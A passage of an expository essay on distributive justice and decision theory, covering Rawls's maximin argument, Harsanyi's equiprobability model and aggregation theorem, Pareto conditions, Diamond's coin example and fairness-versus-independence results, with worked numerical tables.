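Rawls supports his two principles with an analogy to the older maximin rule for one person's choice under uncertainty (section 1). He writes that his principles are those someone would choose for a society in which an enemy will assign their place. Rawls doesn't think maximin is a sensible rule in general. He illustrates the rule with three options whose results, in hundreds of dollars, depend on unknown circumstances.

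| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| B | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects C because C's worst result is a gain of $500. It would select C no matter how unlikely circumstance 1 was. If that circumstance had a 10% chance and the others 45% each, C would have an expected gain of $680, compared with $830 for A and $865 for B.

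According to Rawls, this degree of caution is reasonable when the chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options. He argues that the original position meets all three conditions to a high degree, because the veil of ignorance hides the information needed to estimate probabilities, his two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, and other principles might permit intolerable outcomes.

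A principle of maximising average utility could allow a majority to restrict the religious freedom of a small minority if the majority benefited enough. Rawls argues that people who might turn out to belong to the minority would not risk their religious freedom for more income.

This is a stronger argument for equal liberties than for the difference principle. A society that guarantees liberties and a decent income has ruled out the intolerable results, so the argument gives it no reason to raise the lowest income as far as possible, rather than the average.

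### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had written about impartial choice of this kind in 1953, four years before Rawls first did so in print. He restates his model in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). To make a moral judgement between two social systems, we should choose as if we had the same chance of being each member of society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. In a society of n people, each chance is 1/n. A chooser who maximises expected utility then values the society at

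(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ,

which is its average utility. Take the outcomes (3, 3, 3) and (2, 9, 9) from section 1. Their averages are 3 and about 6.7, so Harsanyi's chooser prefers the second, accepting a one-in-three chance of 2 for a two-in-three chance of 9. Harsanyi also gave a separate argument for adding up utilities, which doesn't need the veil (section 4).

Rawls accepts that if people in the original position used probabilities at all, equal ones would be reasonable. But he objects to using them because nothing these people know about their society supports the estimate, and because they have to justify their choice to descendants who will live with the results.

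Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between two bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you take the first, you are acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. In the same way, he argues, a person who follows maximin is acting as if the worst result were almost certain, which is hard to justify.

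However, people do not always act as if they had probabilities in mind. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, describes a choice between two urns of 100 balls. One holds 51 red balls and 49 white, while the other holds red and white in unknown proportions. Many people draw from the known urn both when red wins a prize and when white does. The first choice suggests they think the other urn has fewer than 51 red balls, and the second suggests they think it has more. Peres notes that many people still want the known urn after someone points out the inconsistency. This shows that Harsanyi's argument relies on a standard of rationality that Rawls could dispute, though it doesn't show that these people are right to want the known urn.

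The economist Kenneth Arrow thought the two positions were closer than they look. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), he points out that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities already include people's aversion to risk, so a very cautious chooser can still maximise average utility. Let U be any positive measure of how well off a person is, with higher numbers meaning better off. For any a above 0, −1/Uᵃ rises with U, so it could be the utility function of someone who dislikes risk. A larger a means a stronger dislike. Suppose two people have U-values of (4, 4) in one society and (3, 12) in another.

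| a | Average for (4, 4) | Average for (3, 12) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.250 | −0.208 | (3, 12) |
| 2 | −0.0625 | −0.0590 | (3, 12) |
| 3 | −0.0156 | −0.0188 | (4, 4) |

As a increases without limit, the ranking approaches maximin but never reaches it, because for any finite a, a gain to someone else can outweigh a small enough loss to the worst-off person. With a = 3, for instance, the chooser still prefers (3.9, 12) to (4, 4).

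Other theorists have proposed choosers who are more cautious than Harsanyi's but less cautious than Rawls's. *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness* (Chung, 2022) describes a proposal by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which people behind the veil give extra weight to the worse possibilities. The resulting rule gives more weight to the relatively badly off, but everyone's well-being still counts. So the veil alone doesn't lead to maximin, and the result depends on how cautious we assume the people behind it are.

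### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi thought maximin led to absurd choices. Suppose you live in New York and must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires you to fly out at once. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires you to stay in New York, however safe the flight is and however much better the job.

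That example concerns one person's choice under uncertainty, but Harsanyi's others are about justice between people. In one, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient because he is worse off, even though it would do the other patient much more good.

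In another example, a society of two people has met their material needs and has a surplus it can't divide. It could teach higher mathematics to one of them, who has exceptional talent and a passion for the subject. Or it could give remedial training to the other, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie his shoelaces and get some minor satisfaction from it. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle again requires the smaller benefit, and would do so however many people had to give up their education.

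In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls replies that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he sets out to defend the first without relying on the second. If he can do that, the Chicago job example is irrelevant to his argument. He answers the examples of the patients and students by calling maximin "a macro not a micro principle", which means it doesn't tell doctors how to treat their patients.

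Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". A country also has to decide whether scarce medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked whether the basic principles of morality change above some number of people.

Rawls has a better reply than the one about size. Health is not among the social goods that the difference principle distributes, so being gravely ill doesn't by itself make someone least advantaged in his sense. But Arrow imagines a person with haemophilia who needs treatment costing about $4,000 a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as anyone else. If only income counts, the principle treats this person as equal to a healthy person with the same income. If health counts too, we need to know how much income a given improvement in health is worth, and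 people will disagree about that for the same reasons they have different utility functions.

Because the difference principle measures primary goods, it can also fail to maximise the lowest level of well-being. In Chung's model of an economy, utilitarianism gives every member of society more well-being than Rawls's two principles do when people's productive abilities differ enough. A rule that maximised the lowest level of well-being could not have this result, because any arrangement that gave everyone more well-being would also raise the lowest level.

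None of this helps a designer who applies maximin directly to utilities. The cancer patient's utility is lower than the other patient's, whatever his income, so Harsanyi's examples apply in full.

### Pennies and billions

A related objection is that maximin ignores how much the better-off gain or lose. Under the difference principle, whether a policy that gives them another billion dollars is just could depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. In Arrow's medical example, maximin would apparently require a treatment that barely keeps people alive, with little satisfaction, even though it costs so much that everyone else becomes poor.

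Rawls answers that such cases don't arise in a society that satisfies his other principles. He expects that, with equal liberties and open careers, raising the prospects of the better-off will also raise those of the worst-off, at least up to a point, because higher rewards pay for training and encourage effort. Arrow replies that a government can easily benefit the rich at the expense of the poor, for example by cutting both welfare payments and the top rate of income tax. He adds that if everyone's prospects did rise together, maximin and the utilitarian sum would recommend the same policies.

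The difference principle also gives a troubling answer to how much we should save for future generations. If technology will make later generations richer than we are, anything we save for them is a transfer from the poor to the rich. Harsanyi infers that the difference principle would require us to save nothing. Rawls avoids this conclusion by assuming that people in the original position care about their descendants, which Harsanyi regards as an arbitrary addition. Simple utilitarian calculations can require too much saving, even more than half of a society's income.

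These exchanges show how much the difference principle depends on the conditions in which it is applied. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls lists these conditions, including that the prior principles of justice already hold and that a society can adjust its institutions more or less continuously. If we ignore them, he writes, "we get nonsense". Harsanyi himself was willing to use maximin as an approximation in practical work, such as studies of income tax.

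### What the dispute is about

In the same book, Rawls concedes that readers such as Arrow and Harsanyi had "not unreasonably" taken the difference principle to depend on a strong aversion to uncertainty. He agrees that this would be a very weak argument. He explains that maximin merely helps to organise the reasoning in the original position, by making people ask which of their interests they could not bear to lose.

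Rawls now compares his principles with two alternatives. The first is average utility, which he rejects mainly because it could endanger basic liberties. The second is a mixed view that keeps equal liberties and fair opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility above a guaranteed minimum. He argues against this view mainly from reciprocity, the idea that those who gain more from social cooperation should gain in ways that also benefit those who gain less.

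Rawls also stresses that people in the original position are making an agreement, which they must be able to keep whatever position they turn out to have. Unlike a gambler, who can try to recover from a loss, someone who has agreed to a principle has no excuse for abandoning it when it turns out badly for them. Rawls calls this difficulty the *strains of commitment*. Harsanyi argues instead that anyone denied a life-saving drug for the sake of a small benefit to the worst-off would have a legitimate complaint against an ancestor who had voted for maximin.

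On this reading, Rawls and Harsanyi have different moral ideals, and each describes the impartial chooser in a way that expresses his own. Neither has made a mistake about rational choice. Harsanyi nearly acknowledges this in a footnote, where he allows that equal probabilities may simply express the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight. Rawls wants institutions that free and equal citizens could each accept from their own position. We can use decision theory to work out what follows from either ideal, but not to decide which ideal to adopt.

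Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement over maximin to the continuity axiom from section 1, which implies that a small enough risk of a terrible result is worth taking for an ordinary gain. Rawls could reject this for basic liberties, holding that no increase in income justifies any risk of losing them. Daskal thinks this reply might support part of the first principle but not the difference principle. That seems right, since people often risk a slightly lower income for the chance of a much higher one.

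Rawls was also willing to describe people in the original position as maximising a utility function, provided it represents the needs of free and equal citizens and not people's actual preferences. He supposed that any conception of justice could be expressed as maximising "a suitably doctored utility function", and thought this trivial. The claim is less trivial if the function's expected value must also rank lotteries correctly.

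### Other views of a just distribution

Someone can care about the badly off without accepting maximin. *Prioritarians* hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that large enough benefits to others can outweigh it. For example, we can represent this view by adding the square roots of people's utilities. The outcome (2, 9, 9) then scores about 7.4 and (3, 3, 3) about 5.2, so the unequal outcome is better, as it was under utilitarianism. But if the unequal outcome were (0, 5, 5), it would score about 4.5 and be worse than (3, 3, 3), although its total utility would still be higher.

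*Sufficientarians* think that justice requires everyone to have enough, and that any inequalities remaining once everyone does are not unjust. They have to set a threshold for "enough" and explain why someone just below it has a much stronger claim than someone just above it.

Another common view is that people should get what they deserve or have earned. Arrow recalls that his elementary economics students thought it self-evident that people are entitled to whatever they produce, and that he had trouble persuading them it was not. Rawls accepts that some people have better characters than others, but he thinks citizens disagree too deeply about moral worth to distribute income by it. He would give people what they can legitimately expect under fair public rules.

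A theory of rights limits how we may treat people, whatever the benefits. Rights and entitlements are a problem for any social welfare function, because its only input is a list of utilities. Two people might have utilities of 6 and 4 because they traded fairly or because one robbed the other, and the function must give both cases the same value. A utility function over histories doesn't have this limitation, because it can depend on how each person got what they have.

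### Choosing behind a veil in the laboratory

Researchers have also studied what people choose when they don't know their position. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer report experiments in which groups of five discussed four ways to distribute income and adopted one only if they all agreed. The experimenters then assigned each member to an income class at random and paid them accordingly.

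| Principle | Share of groups that chose it |
|---|---|
| Highest average income, with a guaranteed minimum | about 78% |
| Highest average income | about 12% |
| Highest average income, with a limit on the gap between rich and poor | about 9% |
| Highest minimum income | about 1% |

The most popular principle closely resembles the mixed view in Rawls's second comparison. Most groups wanted to protect the worst-off without giving them absolute priority.

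Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, report five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, each participant played a wood-gathering game in a group of four. Some players had fields full of trees and others had sparse ones. An AI assistant could either work mainly in the dense fields, which would produce the most wood overall, or help the players with the sparse fields. Participants who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than participants who did know.

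The results differ partly because the participants had different options. Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer a guaranteed minimum, so a participant who wanted to protect the worst-off had only one way to do it. Helping the worst-off first is also compatible with prioritarianism, so their result doesn't support maximin specifically.

Experiments like these also do not recreate the original position. The participants knew their own tastes and values, and they chose how to divide small payments, with no basic liberties at stake. Even a perfect experiment would show only what people choose, and people can choose an unjust principle.

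The experiments do bear on some factual claims in the dispute. Weidinger and colleagues found that attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain participants' choices, and that those behind the veil more often mentioned fairness when explaining them. This fits Rawls's later view that concern for the worst-off need not come from fear of uncertainty. Participants who had chosen behind the veil were also more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. This is only modest evidence about the strains of commitment, because giving up some wood in a game is much easier than accepting a lower income for life.

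## Must a utility function for a group be a weighted sum?

In 1955, Harsanyi published an argument for adding up utilities that doesn't involve a veil of ignorance. He assumed the expected utility axioms and a principle that few people would reject at first sight: if every member of a group is indifferent between two prospects, the group should be indifferent too. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Maximin is not a weighted sum, so a designer who wants to use it has to reject one of his premises.

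### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's *aggregation theorem* assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the group's ranking of the same lotteries also satisfies them, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. The third condition is called *Pareto indifference*. The group's ranking can be an official's or a designer's judgement of what is better for everyone taken together, and need not come from a vote.

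Choose any utility functions u₁, …, uₙ that represent the individuals' preferences and any W that represents the group's ranking. If the three conditions hold, there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

for every outcome, and the same equation holds between the expected utilities of every lottery. The constant b makes no difference to the ranking.

### Where the addition comes from

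A sum follows from the conditions, although none of them includes one. Let Vᵢ(L) be person i's expected utility from a lottery L, and let W(L) be the group's.

If each person has the same expected utility under two lotteries, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's expected utility is therefore a function F of only the individual expected utilities V₁(L), …, Vₙ(L).

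Mixing two lotteries also mixes their lists. If we take L with probability p and K otherwise, each person's expected utility is pVᵢ(L) + (1 − p)Vᵢ(K). The group maximises expected utility as well, so its value for the mixture is pW(L) + (1 − p)W(K). For any two lists v and w that lotteries can produce, this means that

F(pv + (1 − p)w) = pF(v) + (1 − p)F(w).

Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows why, using an example with two people and some fruit. The same steps work for the two scholarship candidates from section 1. Suppose the foundation could fund both Ida and Tom, or neither, and that the group's utility for funding neither is 0. We can then compare two ways of using a coin.

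| Lottery | Heads (Ida, Tom) | Tails (Ida, Tom) | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: exactly one scholarship | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) |
| Both or neither | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |

Each candidate has an even chance of a scholarship under both lotteries. Ida and Tom are therefore indifferent, and so is the group, which gives

½W(10, 0) + ½W(0, 10) = ½W(10, 10) + ½W(0, 0).

W(10, 10) = W(10, 0) + W(0, 10), because W(0, 0) is 0. This means the value of helping both candidates is the value of helping Ida alone plus the value of helping Tom alone. The same comparison works for any other pair of utilities, so W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y).

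We still need to show that W(x, 0) is proportional to x. For Ida, a 40% chance of the scholarship is as good as an outcome with utility 4. If Tom has 0 either way, both candidates are indifferent between that chance and that outcome, so W(4, 0) must be 40% of W(10, 0). The same reasoning applies to every value of x, and to Tom. The group's utility is therefore a fixed number times Ida's utility plus a fixed number times Tom's.

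The table also shows a preference that the theorem excludes. The candidates always end up equal under "both or neither" and never do under M. Someone who cares about equality might therefore prefer "both or neither", but Pareto indifference rules this out because neither candidate has a preference between the two.

This proof assumes that any outcome for Ida can occur together with any outcome for Tom. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's original proof made the same assumption without stating it, as Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. Later proofs avoid the assumption, but they use more algebra and the weights may not be unique.

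### What determines the weights

Pareto indifference allows weights of any sign, so a group that subtracted Tom's utility from Ida's would satisfy it. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to reinforcement learning, keeps this weak condition because the group may want to do the opposite of what a sociopath prefers if everyone else is indifferent.

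Two stronger principles restrict the signs of the weights. *Ex ante Pareto* holds that if everyone has a higher expected utility under one prospect, that prospect is better for the group. If Tom's weight were negative, we could give him a large gain and Ida a tiny one, and the group's utility would fall even though both were better off. *Strong Pareto* combines Pareto indifference with the rule that a prospect is better if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. With this principle, we can always choose weights that are all positive.

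According to *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015), the weights are unique only if nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant. For example, if Ida's utility equaled Tom's in every possible outcome, weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or even 3 and −1 would all give the same group utility.

Equal weights need a further assumption. If we double all of Ida's utilities and halve her weight, the group's ranking stays the same, so anyone can make the weights equal by changing the scales. Equal weights are meaningful only if Ida's and Tom's utilities are on a common scale. In that case, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If equal utilities mean equal well-being, options A and B, with utilities (10, 0)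 and (0, 10), differ only in this way, so the two weights must be the same.

### The coin and the small grants

Let Ida's weight be a and Tom's weight c. Option A gives the scholarship to Ida, B gives it to Tom, C gives both a small grant, and M is a coin toss between A and B.

| Option | Expected utilities (Ida, Tom) | Group's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10a |
| B | (0, 10) | 10c |
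| C | (4, 4) | 4a + 4c |
| M | (5, 5) | 5a + 5c |

If no weight is negative and at least one is positive, M is better than C, so C is never best. M is never better than both A and B, because its value is halfway between theirs. With equal weights A, B and M tie, and with unequal weights one of the sure scholarships is better than the coin toss.

Negative weights can put C first. If both are −1, C has a value of −8 and the other three options have −10. But C comes first only because it gives the candidates the lowest total. Weights of either sign can produce any utilities for A, B and C. No two different lotteries over these options give both candidates the same expected utilities, so Pareto indifference never applies. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) makes the general point that if people's preferences are diverse enough, every expected utility ranking of a menu is some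 linear combination of theirs. On a short menu, then, the restriction comes from the signs of the weights.

We can reach both results about the scholarship without the full theorem. C cannot be best under ex ante Pareto, because both candidates have an expected utility of 4 under C and 5 under M. If the group maximises expected utility, M cannot be better than both A and B, whatever the group cares about, because the group's value for M is the average of its values for A and B.

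### Do the numbers measure well-being?

Harsanyi thought the theorem supported utilitarianism. Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics but disagreed, because utilitarians want to add up well-being, while the theorem adds up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

Weymark's version of the objection starts from the fact that these utilities only represent preferences. If we calculated everyone's expected utilities and then cubed them, the new numbers would rank every lottery in the same order, but the group's utility would now be the sum of their cube roots. Nobody's preferences would have changed, so the sum seems to reflect our choice of numbers as much as anything about the group.

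Sen's version is about what the numbers mean. Suppose that 0, 4 and 10 measure the candidates' well-being, and that their utilities are the square roots of these numbers. With equal weights, C has a group utility of √4 + √4 = 4, while A, B and M each have about 3.16. C is now the best option, although it gives the candidates less total well-being. Preferring C to M doesn't violate ex ante Pareto, because each candidate has a utility of 2 under C and an expected utility of about 1.58 under M. This group satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions but is prioritarian about well-being.

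Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but argue that the theorem is still important, because it links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. If a gamble with well-being is exactly as good for a person as receiving its average for certain, the group should maximise total well-being. If risk makes the gamble worse than that, the group should give priority to the badly off. A utilitarian could therefore complete Harsanyi's argument by defending what the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. But the hypothesis has the awkward consequence that risking all your well-being on an even chance of doubling it would be just as good for you as keeping what you have.

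Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close the gap without assuming the hypothesis directly. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and suppose that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions, total well-being and a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities then both represent the same ranking of outcomes. They prove that this is possible only if each person's well-being is itself a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. Any other group ranking that meets Harsanyi's conditions must then be a weighted sum of well-being.

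This is a good answer to the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism. It is unlikely to persuade anyone to accept utilitarianism, because a prioritarian could start with a sum of square roots of well-being and conclude by the same reasoning that those square roots are the utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to answer Sen, not to establish utilitarianism.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Hilary Greaves questions whether Sen ever had a separate quantity to appeal to. She compares well-being to the size of a cube. We can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. She thinks that before decision theory, "twice the gain in well-being" was probably unclear in the same way. Harsanyi gave the phrase a precise meaning, and the dispute about whether he was entitled to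 do so is largely about words.

But there are other ways to give it a precise meaning, such as counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, or asking how many years in one condition are as good as one year in another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that each method has its own contestable assumptions. For example, counting noticeable differences implies that more sensitive people gain more from the same improvement in their circumstances. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers an argument from measurement theory by Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but doesn't think it settles the matter in Harsanyi's favour.

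The objection affects how we may describe the group's ranking, but it doesn't loosen the constraints on that ranking. If 0, 4 and 10 are the candidates' von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, both candidates prefer the coin toss to the small grants, whatever well-being turns out to be. A designer who puts C first therefore overrides a preference they share.

### When people disagree about the probabilities

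The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. This is harmless with a fair coin, but people often disagree about how likely a war is or whether a policy will work. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato explain what happens when each person has their own probabilities and utility function, the group also has both, and the group obeys strong Pareto. If two people have different utility functions and agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects, these conditions can all hold only if those two people have identical probabilities.

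With two people and two possible states of the world, the weighted sum of the people's expected utilities has four terms, one for each person in each state. The group's expected utility has only two, one for each state. The four terms can reduce to two for every prospect if both people assign the same probabilities to the states, or if both have the same utility function. Otherwise, one of them must have a weight of zero, which makes the other a dictator.

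The trouble arises because people can agree on a prospect for incompatible reasons. In Mongin and Pivato's example, a prospect helps one person in one state and the other person in the other state. The prospect could be a joint venture that depends on the weather. Without the venture, each person has a utility of 0.

| | Probability of rain | Utility if it rains | Utility if it is dry | Expected utility |
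|---|---|---|---|---|
| First partner | 0.6 | 20 | −10 | 8 |
| Second partner | 0.4 | −10 | 20 | 8 |

Both partners want to go ahead only because each expects to win. Mongin and Pivato call this *spurious unanimity*. The problem would be worse if the loser got −25 instead of −10. Each partner's expected utility would still be positive, at 2, but their utilities would add up to −5 whatever the weather. Ex ante Pareto would recommend the venture even though it is certain to lower the group's total utility when both partners are weighted equally.

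The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. Mongin and Pivato reply that even this agreement can mislead. Suppose three states have probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One person learns that the third state has not occurred, and another learns that the first has not occurred. Each now gives the middle state a probability of about 4%, so any average of their probabilities is also about 4%. But someone who combined what they know would be certain that the middle state had occurred.

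More flexible models of belief don't remove the difficulty. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves another impossibility result for a broader class of preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who accept the same range of probabilities as plausible and still agree on a reform for conflicting reasons.

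A designer can avoid the conflict by calculating everyone's expected utility with a single set of probabilities, ideally the ones the evidence best supports. The theorem then applies again. But ex ante Pareto now concerns what people would prefer if they accepted those probabilities, so following it may mean overruling their actual preferences.

### What an egalitarian has to give up

With equal weights, moving one unit of utility from a well-off person to a badly off person leaves the sum unchanged. Unequal weights don't solve this, because each person's weight stays the same however well or badly off they are. So if individuals satisfy the expected utility axioms and everyone uses the same probabilities, a group that cares about inequality in these utilities must break one of Harsanyi's other conditions.

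The two kinds of maximin violate different conditions. Ex ante maximin ranks M above both A and B. This satisfies ex ante Pareto but violates independence, under which a coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either. Ex post maximin gives M the average of A's and B's values, as expected utility theory requires, but it violates ex ante Pareto by ranking C above M even though both candidates have a higher expected utility under M.

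Less extreme views face the same choice. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) notes that a prioritarian sum also fails ex ante Pareto if it applies a concave function, such as the square root, to von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. This differs from the earlier example, where the square roots were the utilities. Here both candidates still prefer M to C, but the sum of the square roots is higher on average under C.

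A group that departs only slightly from the Pareto principle must still have a utility function close to a weighted sum. When nobody prefers prospect Y to prospect X, such a group may rank X below Y, but by at most ε on its own utility scale. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that the group's utility function is then always within ε/2 of a weighted sum with non-negative weights. In the scholarship example, ex post maximin gives C a value of 4 and M a value of 0, so ε is 4. This is a large departure, because 4 is the whole range of its values across the four options.

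*Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, concludes that we must either become average utilitarians or "stop defining rationality as expectation maximization". It omits a third option, which is to keep expected utility for the group and reject ex ante Pareto. A group ranking that is sensitive to inequality in von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities must either violate the expected utility axioms or violate ex ante Pareto by sometimes favoring a prospect that gives every person a lower expected utility.

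## Can maximising the lowest expected utility be rational?

Ex ante maximin respects the preferences that people share, but it violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Anyone who wants to use it has to explain how a rational group could reject that axiom. The best-known argument for rejecting it concerns a coin toss.

### Diamond's coin

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's theorem with a case in which tossing a coin for a good seems better than handing it to someone. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give a medical version in which a hospital has one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should hold a lottery, because the patient who goes without will at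 least have had a fair chance.

The foundation's choice from section 1 has the same structure. Option A gives the scholarship to Ida, B gives it to Tom, and under M a fair coin toss decides. The winner gets a utility of 10 and the loser gets 0. The lowest expected utility is 0 under A and B but 5 under M, so ex ante maximin ranks M above both. This violates independence, because A and B are equally good, and independence then requires an even mixture of A and B, which is M, to be as good as an even mixture of B with itself, which is B.

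Suppose the coin is biased, so that Ida wins with probability p. Her expected utility is then 10p and Tom's is 10(1 − p). The lower of the two rises from 0 at p = 0 to 5 at p = ½ and falls back to 0 at p = 1. Under expected utility theory, the value of the mixture must follow a straight line from the value of B to the value of A, so it can't peak in the middle. No assignment of numbers to these two outcomes can therefore represent ex ante maximin. Breaking the tie between A and B doesn't help. If A gave Tom 1 instead of 0, A would be worth 1 and B would be worth 0, but the fair toss would still be worth 5.

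Some people reject the intuition about the coin. According to *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence* (Ma and Safra, 2016), Harsanyi doubted that lotteries make a distribution fairer. He added that they would be superfluous even if they did, because we can think of "the great lottery of (pre-)life" as having already given every child an equal chance of being each person. Ma and Safra turn this idea into a theorem that derives utilitarianism without assuming independence. They assume that an impartial observer treats an imaginary chance of being born as someone else exactly like a real chance, and that mixing two options never produces something worse than both. They also impose conditions on impartiality and respect for individual preferences.

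Someone who strictly prefers the coin toss therefore has to value real chances more than imaginary ones. This doesn't seem hard to accept, because the imaginary lottery never gave Tom, the actual person, any chance of a scholarship.

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, gives a more careful reply to Diamond. Imagine a device with the winner's name already written on it. If we could read the name, we would be equally happy with "Ida" and "Tom", so it shouldn't matter if we can't read it. A coin is much like this device, because the way someone tosses it determines the winner, and we just can't predict who that will be. An impartial judge knows that one candidate will win and the other will lose, and doesn't need to know which.

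Fleurbaey suggests that giving Ida the scholarship seems worse because we suspect a bad reason for choosing her, such as being "the niece of the king's butler". If an earlier coin toss had picked her, A and M would plausibly be equally good. His argument about the device compares the options one result at a time, which Diamond's supporters refuse to do. But the earlier-toss example raises the good question of whether an equal chance is valuable in itself or only as evidence that nobody showed favouritism.

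### Fairness to one person and shared fates

Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, prove that much weaker ideas of fairness than maximin also conflict with independence. Suppose Nora slightly prefers $8 for herself and $5 for Sam to $7 each. Now suppose she has to choose before a coin toss. On heads, Nora gets $1,000 and Sam gets nothing. On tails, they get the division she chose. Nora might now choose $7 each, because heads already favours her so much.

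Fudenberg and Levine call this pattern *ex ante fairness for you*. Even a single case violates independence, because the heads result is the same whichever division Nora chooses.

This is a problem for several standard economic models of fairness. One of them, by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, scores an outcome by a weighted average of one's own income, the lowest income and the total income. The model doesn't cover lotteries, but there are two obvious ways to extend it to them. We can average the scores of a lottery's possible outcomes, which keeps independence but loses ex ante fairness, or apply the formula to everyone's expected income, which leaves room for ex ante fairness but breaks independence.

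Their second impossibility result concerns *ex post fairness*, their term for a preference for sharing the same fate. Suppose Nora and Sam are each assigned a side of the same coin and win a prize if it lands on that side. If Sam wins on tails, Nora would like to win on tails too, so that they both win or both lose. Suppose also that her preference between winning on heads and winning on tails doesn't depend on which side is Sam's. Then if Sam wins on heads, Nora must still prefer tails, even though exactly one of them will then win, which is what she wanted to avoid. She can always prefer to share Sam's fate only if she cares about heads and tails for their own sake or has circular preferences.

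Ex ante maximin doesn't take into account whether people share the same fate. It ranks M equally with "both or neither", the lottery from section 4 in which both candidates get a scholarship on heads and neither does on tails, because each candidate has an expected utility of 5 in both lotteries. Fudenberg and Levine show that one can satisfy both kinds of fairness by averaging an ex ante value and an ex post value. With an equally weighted average of the two kinds of maximin, A scores 0, M scores 2.5 and "both or neither" scores 5, which is probably how most people would rank them. The average still breaks independence, because M scores higher than both A and B.

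### A couple and two machines

The researcher Scott Garrabrant has an example of a similar conflict that doesn't involve a fair coin. Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because his preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if Bob gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan as a whole already gives Bob so much.

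We can reproduce this with made-up utilities. Alice's are 5 for Atlanta, 2 for Boston and 2 for California, and Bob's are 1, 6 and 10 respectively.

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 9.2 | 2 | 18.4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.6 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 21.3 |

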